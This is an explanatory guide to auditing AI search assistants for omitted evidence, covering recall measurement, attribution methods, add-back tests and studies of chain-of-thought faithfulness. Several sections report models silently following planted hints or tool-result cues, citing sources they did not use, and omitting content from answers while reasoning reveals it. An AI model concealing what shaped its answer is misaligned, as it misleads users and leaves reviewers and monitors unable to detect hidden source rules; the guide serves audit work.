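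Low recall is normal. In the 2024 track, assessors checked answers of up to 400 words from 45 entries. On the 36 questions where they had edited a model's draft list of facts, the answers fully included 36% of the facts and left out 58% entirely. Nobody was trying to suppress anything, so a recall of 0.5 is weak evidence of suppression unless other assistants do much better on the same question or recall is much lower for one side's facts than for the other's. Even then, a missing fact doesn't show that restoring it would change the answer or that anyone removed it on purpose.

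The 2025 track also divides each question into narrower topics and counts a topic as covered if the answer fully includes at least one of its facts. That suits broad questions but can hide a filter that removes only some of the evidence. An answer that mentioned one of the six harm reports would count as covering the topic "evidence of harm", just as an answer that mentioned all six would.

Writing the facts by hand took assessors about two and a half hours per question, and editing a model's draft took about one. Pradeep and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o both list the facts and mark the answers. The resulting ranking of the competing systems put about 94% of pairs in the same order as a ranking based on human-edited facts and human marking. On a typical single question, the two rankings agreed on only about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When people edited the facts and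 the model only marked the answers, agreement on single questions rose to about 83%. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend it on the list of facts and leave most of the marking to a model.

### Estimating what the reference set lacks

The reference set will be incomplete too. If its documents come from two independent searches, the overlap between the searches can be used to estimate how many relevant documents both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord.

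Suppose one search finds 40 relevant documents and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first search's documents. If the two are independent, it should also have found about half of all the relevant documents that exist. It found 30, so there are about 60:

N = M × n / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Here M and n are the numbers of documents each search found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different documents, so about 10 remain unseen.

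Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, recommend a slightly different formula for small samples, which also comes with a margin of error:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example this gives 59.5, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70, so the number of unseen documents could be anywhere from zero to about 20. Spoor and colleagues got a much narrower interval when they looked for clinical trials in ten years of one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a database search with a hand search and estimated that both had missed two of 160 trials, with an interval of zero to six. An auditor searching the web can't expect nearly as precise an estimate.

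The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a document found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. But two searches often find the same prominent, well-indexed documents, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, there might be 100 relevant documents, 40 of which neither search can reach. The searches could still find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common, and the formula would again give 60.

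A source rule can cause this error. If someone has removed three migraine studies from the index that both searches use, the auditor may find the same seven studies twice and conclude that nothing is missing.

The formula gives too high an estimate when a document found by one search is less likely to appear in the other. If one search mainly covers medical journals and the other newspapers, they might find 40 and 30 documents with only five in common. The formula would then give 240, which is probably far too high.

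*Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, which applied the method to accident records, lists other assumptions, including that the population doesn't change between samples. Web pages appear and disappear, so the auditor should run the searches close together in time. The auditor also has to recognize when two searches have found the same document. If the auditor counts one article at two addresses as two documents, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

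With three or more searches, a statistician can try to model the dependence between them, but the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison of two models on two medical reviews. The models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search is complete. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* advises reviewers who stop early to say how confident they are of having found a given share of the relevant records. An auditor could likewise report finding "50 of an estimated 60 documents" and name the searches behind the estimate.

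### Asking a model what is missing

It would be much quicker to give a model the answer and the evidence and ask what the answer left out, but models have been surprisingly bad at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a measure that penalizes both lines the model fails to list and lines it lists wrongly. When the task was to find inserted lines instead, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

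Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate parts of its input, is the cause, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 36% on average, but an auditor can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are. The models date from early 2025 or before, and an ordinary file-comparison program does this task perfectly, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do, though the attention explanation may still be right.

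In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested a more realistic version of the task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI to write notes from recordings of their consultations, and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one with a single flaw. The flawed note was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. For the answer key, the researchers built lists of facts from the transcripts, because all 98 of the existing clinicians' notes they checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript.

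Eight simple judge designs scored the flawed note below the complete version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy made it flag more notes, but many of the extra flags were on complete notes. Asking the judge eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt didn't produce a usable detector either.

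Two methods did much better, and both have models check a list of facts instead of asking them what is missing. In the first, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and a third checks whether each one is in the note. The second puts similar instructions in a single prompt and lets the model reason at length before it answers.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes without a known problem flagged |
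|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Average of eight overall scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate steps, fact by fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. When the judge received the list but still gave the note one overall score, it ranked 63% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, it ranked 79% correctly. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes an average. A rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. An auditor who relies on average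 recall could miss a single crucial omission for the same reason.

Most of the weak results came from a judge with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on and an ordinary prompt, the judge ranked 67% of the omission pairs correctly, well short of 79%. A better model also helps, since a simple judge from Google's Gemini family caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms. None of the methods reliably caught an omission when the same fact remained elsewhere in the note.

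A model that writes the list of facts can also leave some out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that models were much better at judging whether an item belongs to a set than at listing the whole set. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, model reviewers caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Reasoning closed the gap when a simple rule defined the set, such as words with a double letter, but no such rule defines which evidence is relevant to whether this additive causes migraine. It is therefore safer to find documents through searches and ask a model to judge each one than to have it list the evidence from memory.

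### Why web evidence is harder

A consultation has a transcript that contains everything the note could report. The web has no equivalent, so the judge has to rely on a reference set and can't detect that an answer left out a fact if the set lacks it too. Web sources also contradict and copy one another and vary in quality, so a good answer leaves out a lot on purpose. A judge might flag an answer for omitting a claim that the assistant was right to ignore.

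The step-by-step method's false-alarm rate rose about eightfold when Fox and colleagues moved from their constructed notes to 261 real ones (last two columns of the table). Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the real notes were not guaranteed to be complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 web answers omit something important. At the rates for constructed notes, the method would correctly flag about 25 answers and wrongly flag 24. At the rates for real notes, it would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag about 200. An auditor would have to set the threshold using a sample of web answers that people had already checked, and have someone review each flag.

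### Using other models as the reference

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared models with one another, which avoided the need to build a reference set. They used descriptions of 2,371 political figures that 14 models had written in the six official languages of the United Nations, in response to prompts such as "Tell me about [name]". Another model checked each description for statements that the person had committed or fought international crimes, or had harmed or advanced human rights or the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models included the same point about someone, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as a silent omission. They call this "soft censorship", but don't claim that it is deliberate.

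For example, the models agreed on at least one criminal accusation against 310 of the figures born in one group of developed countries. In English, GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them. Claude, Wenxiaoyan (from China) and YandexGPT (from Russia) tended to omit more than the other models. These three also wrote shorter answers on average, which may explain part of the difference. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted points about them, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed these omissions.

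Agreement between models is easy to measure but makes a poor reference for the most disputed facts. With 14 valid descriptions, 12 must make the same point to reach 80%. If all three Chinese models left out the same accusation against a Chinese politician, at most 11 descriptions could mention it, so the accusation would drop out of the reference and the study would count no model as omitting it. The models agreed on a crime-related point for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Noels and colleagues note that the method may also overstate what non-Western models omit, because most of the models are Western and it may treat Western emphasis as the norm.

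### Who decides what counts as relevant

Two honest auditors can score the same answer differently. Suppose one excludes studies with fewer than 100 patients, which removes the three migraine studies that the answer left out. The answer covers all seven studies left in this auditor's reference set, so it gets a perfect score. Another auditor includes all ten and gives it 0.7. The first auditor has applied the same size rule that an operator could use to hide the three studies.

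Labeling some facts as vital gives an auditor even more influence. The answer's recall is 0.5 if only the harm reports are labeled vital and 1.0 if only the no-harm reports are. The choice of search terms can also slant the audit, as can asking only specialists who have already taken a side. Language models don't remove the problem, since Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same medical details agreed only slightly more often than chance. Written grading instructions raised agreement considerably, though that test used a different pair of models.

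The best protection is to settle the relevance rule, search terms and grading instructions before anyone sees the assistant's answers. The auditor can then check that the rule would treat a study the same way if its result were reversed. People who disagree about the question should nominate documents and label facts without knowing which ones the assistant used. The documents must still meet a minimum standard of quality, or each side could fill the set with weak material and the assistant would lose points for filtering it out.

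The auditor should publish the full set, with a reason for each exclusion, and report the assistant's recall under each side's labels. If both the additive's manufacturer and its critics label the three missing studies vital, the auditor can report a serious omission with some confidence. If only the critics do, readers need to know the manufacturer's objection to those studies before they can judge the recall score.

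## Testing which sources caused the answer

To find out whether the three missing harm reports would have changed the answer, an auditor has to test which documents influence the model's conclusion. A model can cite a page that had no effect on what it wrote, so citations alone don't show which documents mattered.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the statement. For example, a model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. A reader who follows the link will find the claim confirmed, although the model would have written the same thing without the page. Wallat and colleagues call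 this post-rationalization.

Their abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is easy to misread because it is the highest of three rates from a test in which they altered the passages. They tested Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if they had picked that passage at random. The rate was 55% if the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% if it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it.

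The 57% therefore measures how often the trap misled the model, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment shows that the model sometimes attached citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the passage the model had originally cited was still in the context and may well have supplied them.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model from Meta. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state between the two runs to see which parts made it start a citation. Citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Strengthening the parts responsible restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.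 This suggests that the model uses partly separate processes for citing and answering, at least for questions about a single fact.

### Removing documents one at a time

A *leave-one-out test* measures influence directly. The auditor removes one document from the context and calculates how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score of document i = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without i)

Here R is the answer, C is the context and p(R | C) is the probability that the model would write R after reading C. Testing n documents takes n + 1 runs. Each run takes little compute because the model only calculates the probability of an existing answer instead of writing a new one. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this saving. But the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full. Without them, the auditor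 can have the model write many answers with and without each document and compare the conclusions.

For the additive, it is simpler to measure the change in the log odds of harm. Removing one of the three remaining harm reports lowers the careful reader's log odds by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and removing a no-harm study raises them by the same amount, so each harm report scores +0.85 and each no-harm study scores −0.85.

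The test fails when documents repeat one another. Suppose the context contains two copies of one harm report, one from a journal and one from a university website, and the reader correctly counts them as one study. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though removing both would lower the log odds by 0.85.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents such as financial reports, where the text often restates a number from a chart. They hid either one location of a fact or every location. For 41% to 56% of the questions a model had answered correctly, it still answered correctly with one location hidden but failed with all of them hidden. The 41% came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to old models. The test used only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the fact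 appeared more than once.

The solution is to find all the copies of the fact and remove them together. This can show that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

### Random removals and Shapley values

Removing documents in combination can also reveal influence that leave-one-out misses. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this at random. Their method keeps each source with a probability of one half, calculates the probability f that the model would still write the original answer, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results:

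log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if that source was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight w is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets many of them to zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An auditor could use ContextCite in the same way to find a page planted to steer an assistant.

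*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, average a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the other documents, and F(S) is the result when the model reads only that set. In the duplicate example, whichever copy comes first adds 0.85 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of about 0.42. ContextCite also divides credit between copies. Yuan and colleagues found that a passage with copies elsewhere scored about a third as much as a passage without copies.

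Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of documents, which means 64 runs for the six documents in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids these runs by splitting an answer into key points and having a model score how well each source supports each point. This takes much less computation, but it measures support rather than cause, so it can credit a page that the answering model never used.

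### Changing a fact to see whether the answer follows

The auditor can edit a document instead of removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false number, and answered from memory if it repeats the original. The test requires one new answer per fact and can be run without access to the model's probabilities. However, the auditor must control what the model reads.

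The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all from 2024. The share of citable claims that came from the model's memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

These rates depend on how believable the false year is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false year was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 or more. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary behavior. In about a quarter of its answers, this model gave the false year but added that the source looked wrong. Current models are much stronger and would probably detect the error more often.

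The measured rates also depend on how the passages are edited. The first version of the test left the original year in their titles, where the model could still read it, and this roughly doubled the rates.

Abbas and colleagues then used their results to check whether other methods could identify claims that came from memory. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the documents, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

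| Method | Access needed | Runs for n documents | Ability to identify claims from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support check on the passages | Answer and passages | None of the tested model | 0.45–0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | Context and probabilities | n + 1 | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite | Context and probabilities | 32–256 | 0.51 (one model) |
| Exact Shapley values | Context and probabilities | 2ⁿ | Not tested |
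| Predicting the disputed number with and without documents | Context and probabilities | 2 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Changing the fact | Context | One new answer per fact | Used as the standard |

Abbas and colleagues say the support checks failed because a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with that memory. This is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory. The checkers were small models that missed the changed numbers. A better checker might have passed this test and still been no help with a real page that happened to agree with the model's memory.

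Removal was weak for a different reason. If the model can get a fact from another passage or from memory, removing one passage barely changes the answer, even if the model used that passage. The best method in the table has a related flaw, since it mostly detects whether the model can make a claim without documents. Of the 220 claims that one Qwen model could make without documents, 191 still followed the edited passages.

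Asking the model which document mattered most would be easier. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tried this with Llama-3.1-70B, another 2024 model, on 200 disputed yes-or-no questions and compared its replies with leave-one-out scores. The model named the most influential document on only 26% of the questions, while guessing would have given about 11%, with an average of nine documents per question. But the documents changed the model's answer on only 12% of the full set of questions. If no document had much effect, the top two scores may have been almost tied, and naming the wrong one would be a small mistake.

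### Why attribution misses a removed document

A better attribution method wouldn't solve the auditor's main problem. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result with all the documents and the result with none, a rule that *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses to divide credit among search methods:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = F(all n documents) − F(no documents)

For the seven studies in the model's context, the scores are three times +0.85 and four times −0.85, which add up to −0.85. That is the log odds for a probability of 0.30, so the seven studies account for the whole conclusion. The three missing studies get no score because they weren't in the context, and the other scores would be the same if nobody had ever carried them out.

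Leave-one-out, ContextCite and edited facts also test only the documents the model received. They can show, for example, that an answer relied heavily on four reassuring studies, but not that a source rule had removed three worrying ones.

### The add-back test

To measure the effect of a missing document, the auditor has to put it back. An *add-back test* compares the model's conclusion before and after adding a set of omitted documents D to its context:

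effect of D = P(harm | C and D) − P(harm | C)

The documents come from the reference set. In the migraine case, restoring the three harm reports one at a time raises the probability of harm that the careful reader estimates from 0.30 to 0.50, then 0.70, then 0.84.

If the auditor instead adds one study at a time, removing each before adding the next, the result is 0.50 all three times. No single study turns the answer into a warning, but the three together do. It is therefore best to restore all the omitted documents at once, then try smaller sets to see which ones matter. Three documents have only eight combinations, including the original context with none of them restored.

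The auditor also has to restore omitted evidence from both sides. If an assistant had left out three reports of harm and three equally good studies that found no harm, restoring only the reports of harm would make a balanced omission look slanted.

Naphade ran an experiment much like an add-back test, but started without any documents. Four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, first answered from memory and then received up to ten documents that opposed their answer. They changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases, after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 documents. If the context already held one document for each side, they changed their answers less often. Restoring one study to a context that already has seven may therefore have only a modest effect.

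Selvam and Ghosh's replays are a good template for this procedure. They saved complete search sessions, changed one thing, used digital fingerprints to confirm that everything else was identical, and had GPT-5.4 generate only the final answer again. They changed the order or formatting of documents, but the same setup would work for adding a document. An operator can do this, and so can a researcher who supplies the search tool. Someone using a provider's built-in search usually can't add a page to its results.

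This replay tests only the last step, so it misses any effect of the source rule on later searches. To measure that effect, the auditor must switch off the rule and repeat the whole search. If the system prompt tells the model to ignore certain sources, the auditor should also run the add-back test without that instruction. Otherwise, the model may ignore the restored documents, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

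### What can distort the result

In Selvam and Ghosh's sessions, the model cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Most of that gap is probably because better pages rank higher. When they swapped two comparable documents, the higher position raised a document's chance of citation by only eight percentage points, and a second test found no effect. Naphade found that document order also had a small effect on conclusions. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original view if the document that agreed with it came first. An auditor can control for order effects by varying the restored document's position from run to run.

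The restored document should also be formatted like the others. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote pages as plain prose or with headings and lists, and the structured versions received, on average, half a citation more per answer. A neatly formatted summary of a missing study could therefore get more attention than the page the search tool would have returned.

Adding documents also makes the context longer. Liu and colleagues estimate that a document's measured influence falls by about 0.68% for every 1% increase in the number of documents. Going from seven documents to ten would therefore cut each document's influence by about a fifth. To separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of the evidence, the auditor can add three irrelevant documents of similar length in another set of runs.

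Repetition can hide a study's effect on the answer. If a review article in the context already describes the missing study, restoring the study may change little, even though the answer depends on its findings. The auditor should first remove every passage that mentions the study and then add the study back. Repetition can also exaggerate an effect. All four models Naphade tested changed their answers more often after reading several paraphrases of one document than after reading different documents. For Llama, the rates were 70% and 63%. If restoring a press release changes the answer, the auditor should check whether adding a paraphrase of a study already in the context changes it just as much.

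A single pair of answers proves very little about whether a source caused a change, because answers also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical runs, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document changed. Correctness seems more stable, since GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on only 3% of Yuan and colleagues' comparison questions.

Suppose 30% of answers call the additive harmful without the missing studies, and 50% do with one of them restored. By the standard sample-size formula, an auditor needs about 93 answers under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If restoring all three studies raises the share to 84%, about 12 answers under each condition are enough. The smaller sample is another reason to start by restoring all three together.

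The model may have already learned the omitted study's contents during training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3) on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them passages from that set mixed with new ones. Three of the four attribution methods gave lower scores after this training, because removing a passage doesn't remove what a model has learned. When the researchers adapted the methods to distinguish the training passages from the new ones, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

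An add-back test has the same weakness. If the model memorized the three harm reports in training, it may answer 0.84 without them, and restoring them would then have no effect. The auditor can check for this by asking the question with no documents, or by asking the model about each study.

A more thorough check is to give the additive an invented name in all ten documents and repeat the test. If restoring the studies changes the answer for the invented additive but not for the real one, the model is probably drawing on what it learned about the real additive in training.

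## Checking whether the visible reasoning reveals a source rule

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than an add-back test and may reveal an operator's instruction to ignore certain studies, but it can reveal only rules that were included in the model's input.

Suppose all ten migraine studies reach the context, and the rule is an instruction in the system prompt to disregard the journal that published three of the six harm reports. The model might write that it can't use this journal, that seven studies remain and that four of them found no harm. A reviewer would then know that a rule exists, what it targets and how many studies it removed. But the model might instead write "there are seven relevant studies" and continue without mentioning the rule.

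Now suppose the search system filters out the three studies before the model receives anything. The model writes that three studies report harm and four don't, so the additive is probably safe. This accurately describes how it reached its answer. Even a model that withheld nothing could not name the filter, though it might detect a gap if one of the seven studies it received cited a missing one.

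### What faithful reasoning can leave out

Like a faithful citation, faithful reasoning text reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) turns this into three conditions. In these conditions, P is the prompt (everything the model reads), C is the reasoning text (the "chain of thought") and A is the answer.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who reads only the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
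- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once someone has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Reasoning about the seven filtered studies can meet all three conditions, because the filter acts before there is a prompt and the conditions concern only what happens afterwards. Reasoning that follows the instruction without mentioning it can meet them too. A reader can predict the answer from "Three of the seven relevant studies report harm", and changing the count would change the answer, but the instruction has already affected the count. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the reasoning is faithful in this sense and still not learn about the rule.

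### Planting a hint

Researchers measure how often models mention an influence by adding one to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

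It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not consistently better.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searches the reasoning and the final answer for keywords linked to the hint, such as "professor", in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Only 48 cases had them in the answer alone. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. This pattern was much less common in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which had keywords only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases.

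| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it (Claude's judgment) | Keywords in the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

These figures depend heavily on how the researcher measures acknowledgment. A second method in *Lie to Me* accepted any matching phrase and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9%, while Claude, judging whether the answer really depended on the hint, gave 68.3%. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in *Lie to Me*, but only 39% in a 2025 Anthropic study that used less explicit versions.

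Models may also have left some hints unmentioned because those hints didn't affect their answers. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 11% of answers, and a few of those might have changed by chance. The multiple-choice format could also explain the gap between reasoning and answer, since a model that replied with little more than a letter had no room to mention a professor. And some of the keywords, such as "source" and "consistent", might appear in a long reasoning text whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

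Still, someone who reads only the answers will probably miss many influences that the reasoning would have revealed. This affects ordinary users because some providers show them only a summary of the reasoning or none at all.

### When the influence comes through a tool

Young put every hint in the user's question, but an assistant that searches also reads text that its tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears. They asked 15 open-weight models for advice on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included text indicating the user's views. This text was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message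 or in a tool result.

The researchers counted how often the answer followed the user's preference and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. From these they calculated how often models followed it silently:

silent share = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the silent share is the other 60% of that half, or 30% of all answers. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The silent share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

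Asking models for more openness didn't reliably help. Telling them to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became more silent about user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

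Gema and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. Given the context, the reasoning and the answer, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the reasoning raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the reasoning in both cases.

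A user's politics are not a source rule, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model search. They also couldn't determine why the gap exists. But a search tool can attach a note to its results, such as a warning that a certain journal is unreliable, and the model may not mention that note even if a reviewer expects it to.

### Whether silence is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so it may be incomplete without being false. They replaced reasoning that failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. They also found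 that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, much as the instruction about the journal acts through the count of seven studies.

They then tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses per question, kept the n that followed the hint and counted the c that mentioned it. The probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint is

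faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model reached about 0.9 with 16 responses, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in the metadata, extra responses hardly helped any of the three.

If all the questions were alike, a model could score 0.9 while mentioning the hint in only 13% of its responses. The result is a good reason to read many responses, but it also suggests that a single response will usually omit the hint. A reviewer can't know in advance whether a source rule will behave like the professor hint or like the metadata.

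Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that researchers have been too quick to call reasoning unfaithful. But reasoning that omits a source rule is equally unhelpful to someone looking for that rule, whether it is unfaithful or just incomplete.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

A reviewer can also look for content in the reasoning that is missing from the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material Chinese authorities have censored, and asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

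Their main measure was the share of the topic's keywords that survived from the reasoning to the answer:

relevance score = topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning × 100

R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%). Another 72 (11.1%) scored zero because the reasoning used words from the prompt and the answer used none of them. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics.

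Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. For topics about specific events, R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, including "fact" (58 times) and "transparency" (52 times).

The word counts are weak evidence of censorship. "Dimension" was missing 87 times and "core" 69 times, which suggests that V3 writes differently from R1. The comparison group is also small. If R1 gave off-topic answers to 11% of all questions, regardless of subject, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 20 questions. None of the 20 topics was about China, so the study can't separate sensitive Chinese topics from Chinese topics in general. However, the relevance scores differed significantly between the two groups, and the off-topic answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for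 collective action, so a political cause is likely, at least for R1 in early 2025. The study doesn't establish whether the cause was R1's training or a separate filter on its output.

R1 wasn't searching for documents, so the omissions came from the model or from whatever processed its output. The method also applies to an assistant whose rule is an instruction, like the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt. If the reasoning discusses all ten migraine studies and the answer mentions seven, the reviewer knows which three were left out and that this happened after the model read them.

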